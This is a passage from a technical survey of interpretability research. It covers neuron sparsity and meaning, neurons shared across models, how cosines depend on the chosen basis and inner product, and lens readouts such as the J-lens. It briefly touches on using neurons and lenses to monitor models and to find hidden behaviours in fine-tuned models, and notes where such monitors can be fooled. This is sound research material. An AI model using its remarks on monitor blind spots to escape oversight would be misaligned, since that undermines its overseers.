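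The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation has to be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. It has one meaning if we count only the strong activations, and perhaps several if we also count the weak ones. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also varies with a neuron's depth in the network and with what an auditor regards as one thing, and warns against relying on a single score. In small samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons did not respond strongly to an arbitrary mixture of things.

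Hindsight can also mislead auditors, because someone who already has a neuron's examples can often think of something that connects them. The neuron that responds to cats and cars may detect the V shape they share, but an auditor looking for a link might find that one even if the neuron detects something else. In the psychologists' dispute, Armstrong and Soelberg got plausible factors from random numbers. The best protection would be to mix neurons with random directions from the same layer and have auditors judge them without knowing which are which. If 60% of the random directions also appeared to have one main function, the 90% figure for neurons would be much less impressive.

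### How many neurons matter for each token?

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the model barely uses them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, this would reduce the probability the model gives the correct token by about 6% on average.

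Random axes would probably do much worse. After a random rotation, the 4,096 coordinates of an activation vector would look like draws from a Gaussian. Keeping the largest 7.8% of them and zeroing the rest would then discard about 62% of the vector's squared length in every layer.

However, the result for one model does not show how sparse neurons are in general. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token when loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were *dense*, meaning they run every neuron on every token. In Gemma 3, a dense family from Google, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. The other dense families showed the same pattern.

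| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Tigges and colleagues had tested. That model has a shared expert, which runs on every token and which the original experiment left intact. Including it, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

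The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons responded to unusually few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sent them. When it sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

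A larger model may use more neurons because it represents more things, each with a neuron of its own, so the rising numbers don't show that neurons lack meaning. But they weaken the case for judging a neuron by its strongest few percent of activations, at least in dense models such as Qwen3-32B, the source of the 90% estimate. If a dense model needs a fifth of its neurons for each token, some of the activations an auditor dismisses as weak probably affect the model's predictions.

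### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For instance, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Clustering can find a few groups in almost anything, so a small number of modes counts in favour of neurons only if random directions have more. Tigges and colleagues therefore ran random-direction baselines.

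AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model used these descriptions to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would be active in a passage. High accuracy was easier to reach because the comparison passages were random text. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" is too broad but would still score well, since few random passages mention any state.

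Two other tests were harder. In one, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could repair. In the other, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is some of the best evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons respond to, because a description that only summarised the examples its writer had seen would be unlikely to lead to such text.

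### The "John" neuron

Most of these studies describe a neuron by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They translated each neuron's output vector into words with the J-lens, an Anthropic technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

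Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the text calls for the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it calls for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. When the gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds the opposite of its output vector.

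In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Part of this result is unsurprising given the architecture, because a neuron has only one output vector and each pole always pushes the residual stream in the same direction. It is more informative that these vectors nearly always have a coherent interpretation, since a random mixture of features would not. The 1% figure does not count neurons whose positive pole adds one concept and whose negative pole adds an unrelated one, because they never add both at once.

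Whether "John" is one concept depends on the level of description. It is a single word, but the evangelist and the password cracker share only the name. A researcher monitoring a model for talk of hacking would find this neuron nearly useless, even though it responds clearly and consistently to the word.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

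Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with learned directions in practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. So a researcher with good labels for a concept may still do better by learning a direction for it than by choosing a neuron. But neurons need no labels or further training, which helps when nobody knows in advance what to look for. In the same study, they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

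### From neurons to behaviour

Several researchers doubted that Cammarata's essay changed much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

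The measurements Tigges and colleagues published in November somewhat weaken Potts's complaint. Hilton's is harder to answer, because knowing what each neuron does is only the first step towards explaining a model's decision. A list of the neurons that matter for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have 286,000 entries, and explaining the prediction would also require knowing how those neurons interact. The verb agreement circuit was small partly because the task is simple. Cammarata accepts that we still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

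Another doubt concerns the texts researchers use to test neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the critic testingthewaters points out that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so success on familiar text is not enough. The critic would like to see results on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An explanation should also tell a researcher more than reading the prompt would.

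This objection seems right for safety work. A neuron might have one clear role in ordinary text but also activate for other reasons in a prompt designed to confuse the model. The text that agents wrote to activate neurons shows that descriptions can hold beyond the original examples, but those agents were looking for inputs that fit the descriptions. Searching for inputs that activate a neuron but contradict its description would be a stricter test.

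### Neurons shared between separately trained models

If neurons are natural units, we might expect separately trained models to develop some of the same ones. Finding the same subspace in two models would be weaker evidence, because the models could use different axes within it. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that match across models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters. Wes Gurnee and colleagues had earlier studied shared neurons in small GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds.

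Dravid and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of text through pairs of language models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They used the name *Rosetta neurons* for pairs in which each neuron was the other's closest match. The number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to the model's neuron count raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with 50 times as many neurons (2 million instead of 40,000) would have 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons. Larger models therefore have more Rosetta neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of all their neurons.

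Two neurons can be each other's best match and still be weakly correlated. If two layers each had 1,000 independent neurons with equal variance, and one layer was a random rotation of the other, about 500 pairs would be mutual best matches, with correlations of only about 0.11. But the number of such accidental pairs would grow in direct proportion to the number of neurons, faster than the growth Dravid and colleagues observed. Untrained networks also had few matches and showed no trend with size. The activations of the shared neurons identified text from a particular area of programming almost perfectly, and further training on that text worked as well as training on data known to come from that area.

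This is quite different from the residual stream, where the rotations McCann fitted between models were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. At least some neuron axes seem to recur across models, not only the subspaces they span. Zhou and Klindt had likewise found that the more interpretable neurons in vision models tended to have close counterparts in other networks.

The neurons without a match are harder to interpret. Dravid and colleagues found that shared neurons become more selective as models grow, while a growing population of other neurons stays less selective. They attribute this to superposition, proposing that important features get their own neurons and the rest share neurons in ways that differ between models. Cammarata's account could also explain some of it, because a neuron that covers a broad family of related things would be less selective too, and two models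 might divide that family differently. Selectivity alone can't distinguish a broad concept from an arbitrary mixture, but following the unmatched neurons through training could, because under recursive generalization each new input a neuron comes to respond to should be related to something it already detects.

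## What do angles and projections between directions depend on?

Rotating the axes of the residual stream changes every coordinate but no angle. Some other changes also leave the model's outputs the same but do change angles, so a claim about the angle between two directions can still depend on the choice of basis. Researchers usually report angles as *cosines*. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers often treat a cosine of 0.9 as evidence that two directions represent nearly the same concept, and a cosine near zero as evidence that two concepts are independent.

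### Stretching an axis

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the final activation vector with that token's unembedding vector. The outputs therefore determine inner products between an unembedding vector and an activation vector, but not inner products between two activation vectors, because the model never outputs those.

Rescaling an axis can change the cosine between two activation vectors even when the readout is adjusted to keep its outputs the same. For example, the activation vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, and a readout vector of (2, 3) gives outputs of 2 and 5. If we stretch the second axis tenfold and divide the readout's second weight by ten, the activation vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 10), the readout becomes (2, 0.3), and the outputs are still 2 and 5. But the cosine falls to 1/√101 ≈ 0.10. Shrinking the axis tenfold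 instead would have raised it to 0.995. Rescaling can also change which vectors are most similar. At first (1, 1) is equally similar to (1, 0) and (0, 1), but after the stretch its cosine is 0.10 with the first and 0.995 with the second.

The same trick works with any invertible matrix A. For a readout w and an activation h, w′h = (w′A⁻¹)(Ah), so the readouts can undo whatever A does to the activations. Park and colleagues point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the next-token probabilities, so it doesn't determine an inner product. In a real transformer, multiplying one of the last normalisation's learned scales by ten and dividing the matching unembedding weights by ten produces the tenfold stretch without changing the architecture or any output.

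Stretching also affects steering vectors and probe weights differently. Suppose a steering vector and a set of probe weights are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If the second axis is stretched by a factor of 10, the steering vector stretches with the activations to (1, 10), while the probe weights become (1, 0.1) to compensate. Their dot product stays at 2, but their cosine falls to 0.20. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on how the axes are scaled.

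This freedom varies across the network. Earlier in the residual stream, stretching an axis would change the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and RMSNorm would pass the difference on to the outputs. The model's exact symmetries preserve ordinary angles there. Attention heads have much more freedom. Rotating a head's queries and keys together doesn't change its output, and Yao and colleagues note that the same is true of applying any invertible matrix to the queries, provided that the keys undo it. (Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.) Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by using the cosines between stored keys to decide which ones to discard. They don't dispute that it works, but it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs.

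### What penalties in training fix

Training ends with one particular set of weights, so something must determine the scale of each axis. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) worked out what determines it in a simple case, the linear models that recommend films or products. Such a model learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Many services then measure how similar two items are by the cosine between their vectors.

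The model approximates a table X of users' past choices by XAB′. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. To prevent overfitting, developers add a penalty on large numbers, commonly one of these:

- λ‖AB′‖², which penalises the product of the two matrices;
- λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which penalises user vectors and item vectors separately.

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For example, suppose two numbers a and b must multiply to 6. A penalty on the product, (ab)², is 36 whether they are 1 and 6 or 2 and 3. A penalty on each number separately, a² + b², is 37 for 1 and 6 but 13 for 2 and 3, and it is lowest, at 12, when both are √6. Similarly, for matrices, penalizing the product leaves every axis free to stretch, while penalizing each matrix separately fixes the scale and leaves only rotations, which don't affect cosines.

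If the penalty is on the product and the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero, which would imply that no two films have anything in common. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five groups, and found that different scalings of the same trained model greatly changed which items appeared similar.

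Separate penalties make the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. Weight decay similarly acts on each of a network's weight matrices separately, so a trained language model's last layer will usually have a definite scale. But that scale partly depends on how the developers chose to prevent overfitting. Steck and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in deep networks, which combine several kinds of penalty and may apply different ones to different layers.

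*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a reply, attributes the problem to a failure to normalise. If training keeps every vector at length one, the axes can't be rescaled freely, because stretching an axis would change the lengths. This is correct, and it is a good reason to train a search or recommendation system on cosines if people will use cosines to compare its vectors. It doesn't justify using cosines in ordinary language models, whose unembedding vectors can have any length.

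### The causal inner product

If training doesn't supply an inner product, a researcher can choose one based on how it treats concepts. Park and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if they can vary freely and in isolation. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both. Park and colleagues assume that the directions of separable concepts should be perpendicular, and they call an inner product that makes them so a *causal inner product*.

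Checking enough concepts to find one directly would be impractical, so they use the vocabulary instead. They assume that if we pick a token at random from the model's list of tokens, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. This leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = u′C⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The formula measures each direction relative to how much the unembedding vectors vary along it.

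Suppose the direction from English to French is (1, 0) and the direction from male to female is (1, 1). The vocabulary has four words, whose vectors add or subtract each direction: "king" is (−2, −1), "queen" is (0, 1), "roi" is (0, −1) and "reine" is (2, 1). The covariance matrix of these vectors has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The ordinary cosine between the two directions is 0.71, but their causal inner product, computed using this inverse, is 1 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (−1 + 2) = 0.

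The same formula also gives a steering vector. Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse matrix gives (1, −1). Adding this vector to an activation raises the score of "roi" relative to "king" by 2 and leaves the score of "queen" relative to "king" unchanged. Adding (1, 0) instead would raise both relative scores by 2. Stretching an axis can change the ordinary cosine but not the causal inner product, because the covariance matrix changes to match.

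Park and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, using word pairs such as "actor" and "actress". Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, while related ones, such as different verb endings, often were not. The ordinary inner product also did surprisingly well. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) attributes results of this kind to gradient descent, which often produces a roughly Euclidean geometry even though the objective doesn't require one. But in Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product failed to separate the concepts, while the causal one still separated them.

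Park and colleagues also steered the model by adding the male-to-female vector on prompts such as "Long live the". This raised "queen" relative to "king" without affecting "King" relative to "king". The result is useful, but it isn't separate evidence for the premise. Because the scores are linear in the last activation vector, the change in "King" relative to "king" is the causal inner product of the gender direction with the difference between those two words. The steering experiment measures the same near-zero number through the outputs.

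### Is the orthogonality a discovery?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. The objection also covers a follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. Golechha and colleagues, as summarised by Yao and colleagues, give two reasons for doubt. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway. Dividing by the covariance also makes the cloud of unembedding vectors round, which removes any common tilt that would have given unrelated directions a large cosine.

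Nonzero inner products are more informative than zeros, but arithmetic can produce some of those too. Park and colleagues found that the English-to-French direction had a large inner product with French-to-German and almost none with German-to-Spanish. If the average vectors for the languages were all perpendicular and equally long, French minus English and German minus French would still have a cosine of −0.5, because French appears in both with opposite signs. Two differences with no language in common would have a cosine of zero. So the pattern doesn't require any particular arrangement of languages in the model.

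Even if all separable concepts have perpendicular directions, many perpendicular directions have nothing to do with separable concepts. It is therefore risky to infer separability from perpendicularity, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does when it takes near-zero causal inner products between languages' directions as a sign that the languages are approximately separable. Applying the same formula to random word pairs would show how much the near-zero values mean.

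The independence assumption also depends on the vocabulary. It applies to entries drawn uniformly at random from the token list, not to words in actual text, so a different tokeniser could give a different inner product for the same language. In the four-word example, if French words were more often female, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two properties, the formula would give the same two directions a cosine of −0.5 instead of zero. The concepts would be unchanged, and a speaker could still combine them freely.

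Requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular leaves one free number per dimension in the inner product. Each number sets how much length counts along one concept's direction. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers and use the simplest option. Separable concepts stay perpendicular under any choice, but the angles between mixtures of them depend on it.

### What equally good models must share

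If a model's outputs are fixed, its last-layer activations can change by an invertible linear map and little else. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models of the same width give the same probabilities for every input, their final activation vectors differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and many other models that score answers with inner products.

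The proof starts from the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, which equals (w₁ − w₂)′h, where w₁ and w₂ are the tokens' unembedding vectors and h is the activation. If two models always assign the same probabilities, this log ratio is the same in both for every pair of tokens and every text. Taking as many pairs as the activation has dimensions, with difference vectors that are linearly independent in both models, gives a set of linear equations. Solving them shows that one model's activation is a fixed matrix times the other's. Roeder and colleagues call the existence of enough independent pairs diversity, and this condition is easy to meet when a model has tens of thousands of tokens and only thousands of dimensions.

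*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows models of different widths. The linear map then relates only the parts of the activations that affect the outputs. The rest can differ between models in any way, including nonlinearly, without changing the outputs. The paper proves that certain linear properties of the parts that affect the outputs hold either in every model with the same output probabilities or in none of them. For example, suppose a linear probe on a text's activation can recover how likely the model would be to answer "yes" if the text were followed by "Is the text written in English?". Under the theorem's conditions, such a probe exists for every model with the same output probabilities.

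Whether two directions are parallel also has a meaning that doesn't depend on angles. Within the relevant subspace, "easy" minus "easiest" is parallel to "lucky" minus "luckiest" exactly when the log-ratio of the first pair's probabilities is the same multiple of the second pair's in every context. Anyone could check this from the model's predictions, without looking at its activations. The differences need not be parallel outside that subspace, but researchers keep finding that they are parallel in the full space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that training may favour some of the equivalent models over others.

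These theorems require identical probabilities, which separately trained models never have. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that close probabilities don't guarantee linearly related activations. For example, two image classifiers might both be 99.9999% sure that a picture shows a cat, while one gives most of the remaining probability to "dog" and the other to "truck". This difference adds little to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between distributions, because the divergence weights each label by its probability. But the log-ratios of the probabilities differ greatly, and they determine the geometry. Nielsen and colleagues construct models whose divergence shrinks towards zero while their activations stay far from any linear relationship. They also found similar mismatches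 between image classifiers that performed about equally well.

They also define a stricter distance, based on how log-ratios vary, and prove that models close by this measure do have similar activations up to a linear map. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar activations. This is encouraging for large models, but all of these results concern the last layer and don't constrain the middle layers in the same way, which is where researchers find most of the directions they name.

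### Reading a reported cosine

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which changes of description leave them the same. Each measurement in this table stays the same under the changes in its own row and in every row below it.

| Allowed change | Measurements that survive it |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Dimension of a subspace; whether one subspace contains another; whether differences are parallel |
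| Rotation, shift and one overall scale | Cosines between directions; which activations are nearest neighbours |
| Rotation and shift | Lengths; distances; the size of a steering vector |

A cosine between two directions needs a specified inner product, either one that the architecture uses at that point or one that the researcher justifies. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, but they say a more general claim should hold when researchers retrain the model with different seeds.

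Cosines between raw activation vectors also depend on where the origin is. In the earlier example, the outlier dimension was always 30 and the other 1,279 coordinates had variance one, so two unrelated activations would have a cosine of about 900/(900 + 1,279) ≈ 0.41. Subtracting the average activation first reduces the cosine to about zero.

You also can't tell from a cosine whether the model confuses two features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the dot products between feature directions from those between readouts and feature directions, and only the latter determine what a linear readout picks up. Features stored along (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap, with a cosine of 0.71, but a later layer with weights (1, −1) reads the first without interference from the second. If the features were perpendicular, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a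 layer with weights (1, 1) would still mix them.

Even a well-chosen inner product does not determine which axes to use. In the four-word vocabulary, language and gender are perpendicular under the causal inner product. The contrast between "king" and "reine" is also perpendicular to the contrast between "queen" and "roi", although both of these contrasts mix language with gender, much as "courteous praise" mixed favourable with formal. Perpendicularity is therefore not a reason to prefer one pair over the other.

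## How much does the readout decide what a direction seems to say?

Researchers can compare directions by their angles, but to interpret one they need a *readout*, which is any map from an activation vector to something a person can understand, such as a ranked list of words. Two readouts can give quite different words for the same vector, and most readouts give words for any vector, even a random one. If a readout scores 100,000 tokens for a random direction and the scores follow a bell curve, the top token would typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, which looks significant to someone who sees only the top of the list.

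### Three lenses

Let h be the residual stream vector at some layer and U the unembedding. The *logit lens* applies U to h directly, as if h had already reached the end of the model. The *tuned lens* first replaces h with Ah + b. Researchers fit the matrix A and the constant vector b separately for each layer, so that the resulting predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a third readout, the *Jacobian lens* or *J-lens*. It first multiplies h by

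J = average of ∂f(t′)/∂h(t)

where f(t′) is the final layer's vector at position t′. Each entry of the derivative is the rate at which one coordinate of f changes when one coordinate of h changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 text samples and every pair of positions in which t′ is the same as t or later.

| Readout | Token scores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | U norm(h) | Which token would come next if the remaining layers added nothing? |
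| Tuned lens | U norm(Ah + b) | Given h, which token will the model probably predict next? |
| J-lens | U norm(Jh) | In typical contexts, which tokens does a little more of h make more likely, now or later? |

(Here "norm" is the model's last normalisation step.)

The tuned lens, the J-lens and the logit lens can each read a different word from the same vector. Suppose a middle layer represents Mars with strength x, which is 1 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the rest. The later layers give "Mars" a final score of x and "red" a final score of 10 × max(0, x − 0.5), which is 5 when x is 1. The best straight-line fit has a slope of 5 for "red" and 1 for "Mars", so the tuned lens puts "red" first. The J-lens uses the average derivative. For "red", the derivative is 10 in the Mars contexts and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.1. For "Mars", it is always 1, so the J-lens puts "Mars" first. If the middle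 layer stores x along an axis that the unembedding links to an unrelated word, the logit lens returns that word.

Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated subject was Mars, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58% depth, and "Mars" and "red" in the later layers.

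The last two lenses in the table, a least-squares fit and an average derivative, would agree exactly if the activations were Gaussian and the output depended only on them (Stein's lemma). The Mars example breaks the first condition, since x is nearly always zero. Real models break the second as well, because later layers also use information from other positions in the text. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens also counts effects on later tokens.

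The tuned lens can also add words that don't come from the vector being read. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's matrix A had almost no effect, and its predictions differed from the logit lens's almost entirely because of the constant b. Since b is the same for every activation, the words it added contained no information about the vector.

No lens is best for every purpose. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. The J-lens found these concepts most often on all six sets, and the tuned lens found them least often. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst. The concept test suits the J-lens in one respect, because every concept in it was a single token.

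Even a good lens can't show which axes to use, because a mixture of two directions can have as sensible a readout as the directions themselves. A lens without a constant term is linear apart from the normalisation, which doesn't change the order of the scores, so mixing two directions mixes their scores in the same proportions. Suppose "excellent" scores 1 on the "favourable" direction and 0 on the "formal" one, "hereby" scores 0 and 1, and "commendable" scores 0.8 on both. On the sum of the two directions, "commendable" comes first with 1.6, and the other two words score 1. A reader could sensibly label this sum "courteous praise".

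### What the J-lens leaves to choice

The J-lens assigns one direction, a *J-lens vector*, to each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so any activation can be written as a combination of J-lens vectors in infinitely many ways. To narrow this down, Gurnee and colleagues allow at most k vectors in a combination and no negative coefficients. They call the set of all such combinations the *J-space*. They describe the choice of k as "somewhat arbitrary" and usually keep it to 25 or fewer, because at a typical position about 25 J-lens vectors explained more of the activation than random directions did.

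Suppose three J-lens vectors are "orange" at (1, 0), "lemon" at (0, 1) and "fruit" at (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) can be described as one unit of "orange" plus one of "lemon", or as 1.41 units of "fruit". If a description can use only one vector (k = 1), it must be "fruit", while k = 2 allows either description. A ranked list would show all three words, with "fruit" at the top. The lens cannot determine whether the model represents one concept here or two.

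The words also describe only a small part of the vector. The J-space component of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance, after subtracting what random directions would explain. For vectors representing particular concepts, the median was 6–7%. Calculating this component relies on the ordinary inner product to find the nearest point in the J-space, whereas the ranked list doesn't depend on a measure of distance.

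How the tokeniser splits text limits which words the lens can output. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Sonnet 4.5, so the J-lens could show it only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant with about 12,700 whole words, which gave "blackmail" at the same point in the text. A more compute-intensive variant, trained to produce phrases, gave "blackmail him by revealing" for another model on the same text.

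Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the work publicly. The reviewer's team built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens. After ambiguous lines, such as verse that could pass for prose, the lens gave tokens that mean "what does it mean". The reviewer suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar directions that a J-lens can't name because no single token expresses the idea.

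Gurnee and colleagues also tried several versions of the calculation. Their default for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Other versions hold attention patterns fixed, take medians instead of means, or count only some positions. The results were fairly consistent across versions, and ten text samples were enough to beat the other two lenses. But the reviewer pointed out that versions restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured advantage therefore comes from counting later tokens, which changes what the lens measures.

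### Does the J-lens find something in the model?

The best evidence comes from swapping one concept for another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

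Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" vector simply contained a little of the "8" vector, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The same swap also works for different questions, though not for every kind of concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for number words. The number-word failures don't show whether the model handles small numbers without these directions or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

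As a further check, the team built concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder.

| What the team swapped | Questions with the expected new answer |
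|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

A small part of each vector evidently produces most of its effect, and the J-lens captures much of that part. But because the split uses J-lens vectors, the experiment doesn't show that another set of directions would have captured less.

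Gurnee and colleagues searched for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one text position to another without scrambling them. They then applied one random rotation to all the J-lens vectors and searched again. The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so heads should copy the rotated set equally well if only the shape of the set matters. The heads they found for the real vectors copied them much more strongly and faithfully than the best heads for the rotated set copied the rotated vectors. The model's weights therefore act differently on the real directions than on the rotated ones.

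A word can appear in the readout without playing any part in the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, the J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name a famous author in that language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When the model broke lines at a fixed width, it must have been tracking the length of the line somehow, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the number of characters.

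A word in the readout also doesn't have to describe the text. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a JavaScript function was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. A probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely moved. A monitor that labeled the function as Python code because "python" appeared in the readout would have been wrong.

The reviewer accepts that language models have a shared working memory. A model that solves a problem in several steps must store intermediate results where later layers can find them, and the swaps are hard to explain otherwise. But the reviewer doesn't consider the J-lens a canonical way to read this memory, and expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. Probes or sparse autoencoders might read the same memory. The reviewer's assessment seems fair. The evidence supports many individual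 J-lens directions better than it supports the J-space as a natural unit, since the boundary of the J-space depends on the vocabulary and on k. Gurnee and colleagues also regard the lens as an approximation of the model's real structure.

### Labels from example texts

Researchers often name a direction without a lens, by collecting the texts with the largest projections onto it and looking for what they have in common. The choice of texts is then part of the readout. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this choice can matter in BERT, an early language model, using the final-layer vector that represents a whole sentence.

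The Quora questions with the highest values on coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. The highest-scoring sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had searched only one of these collections would have confidently given the coordinate a clear label.

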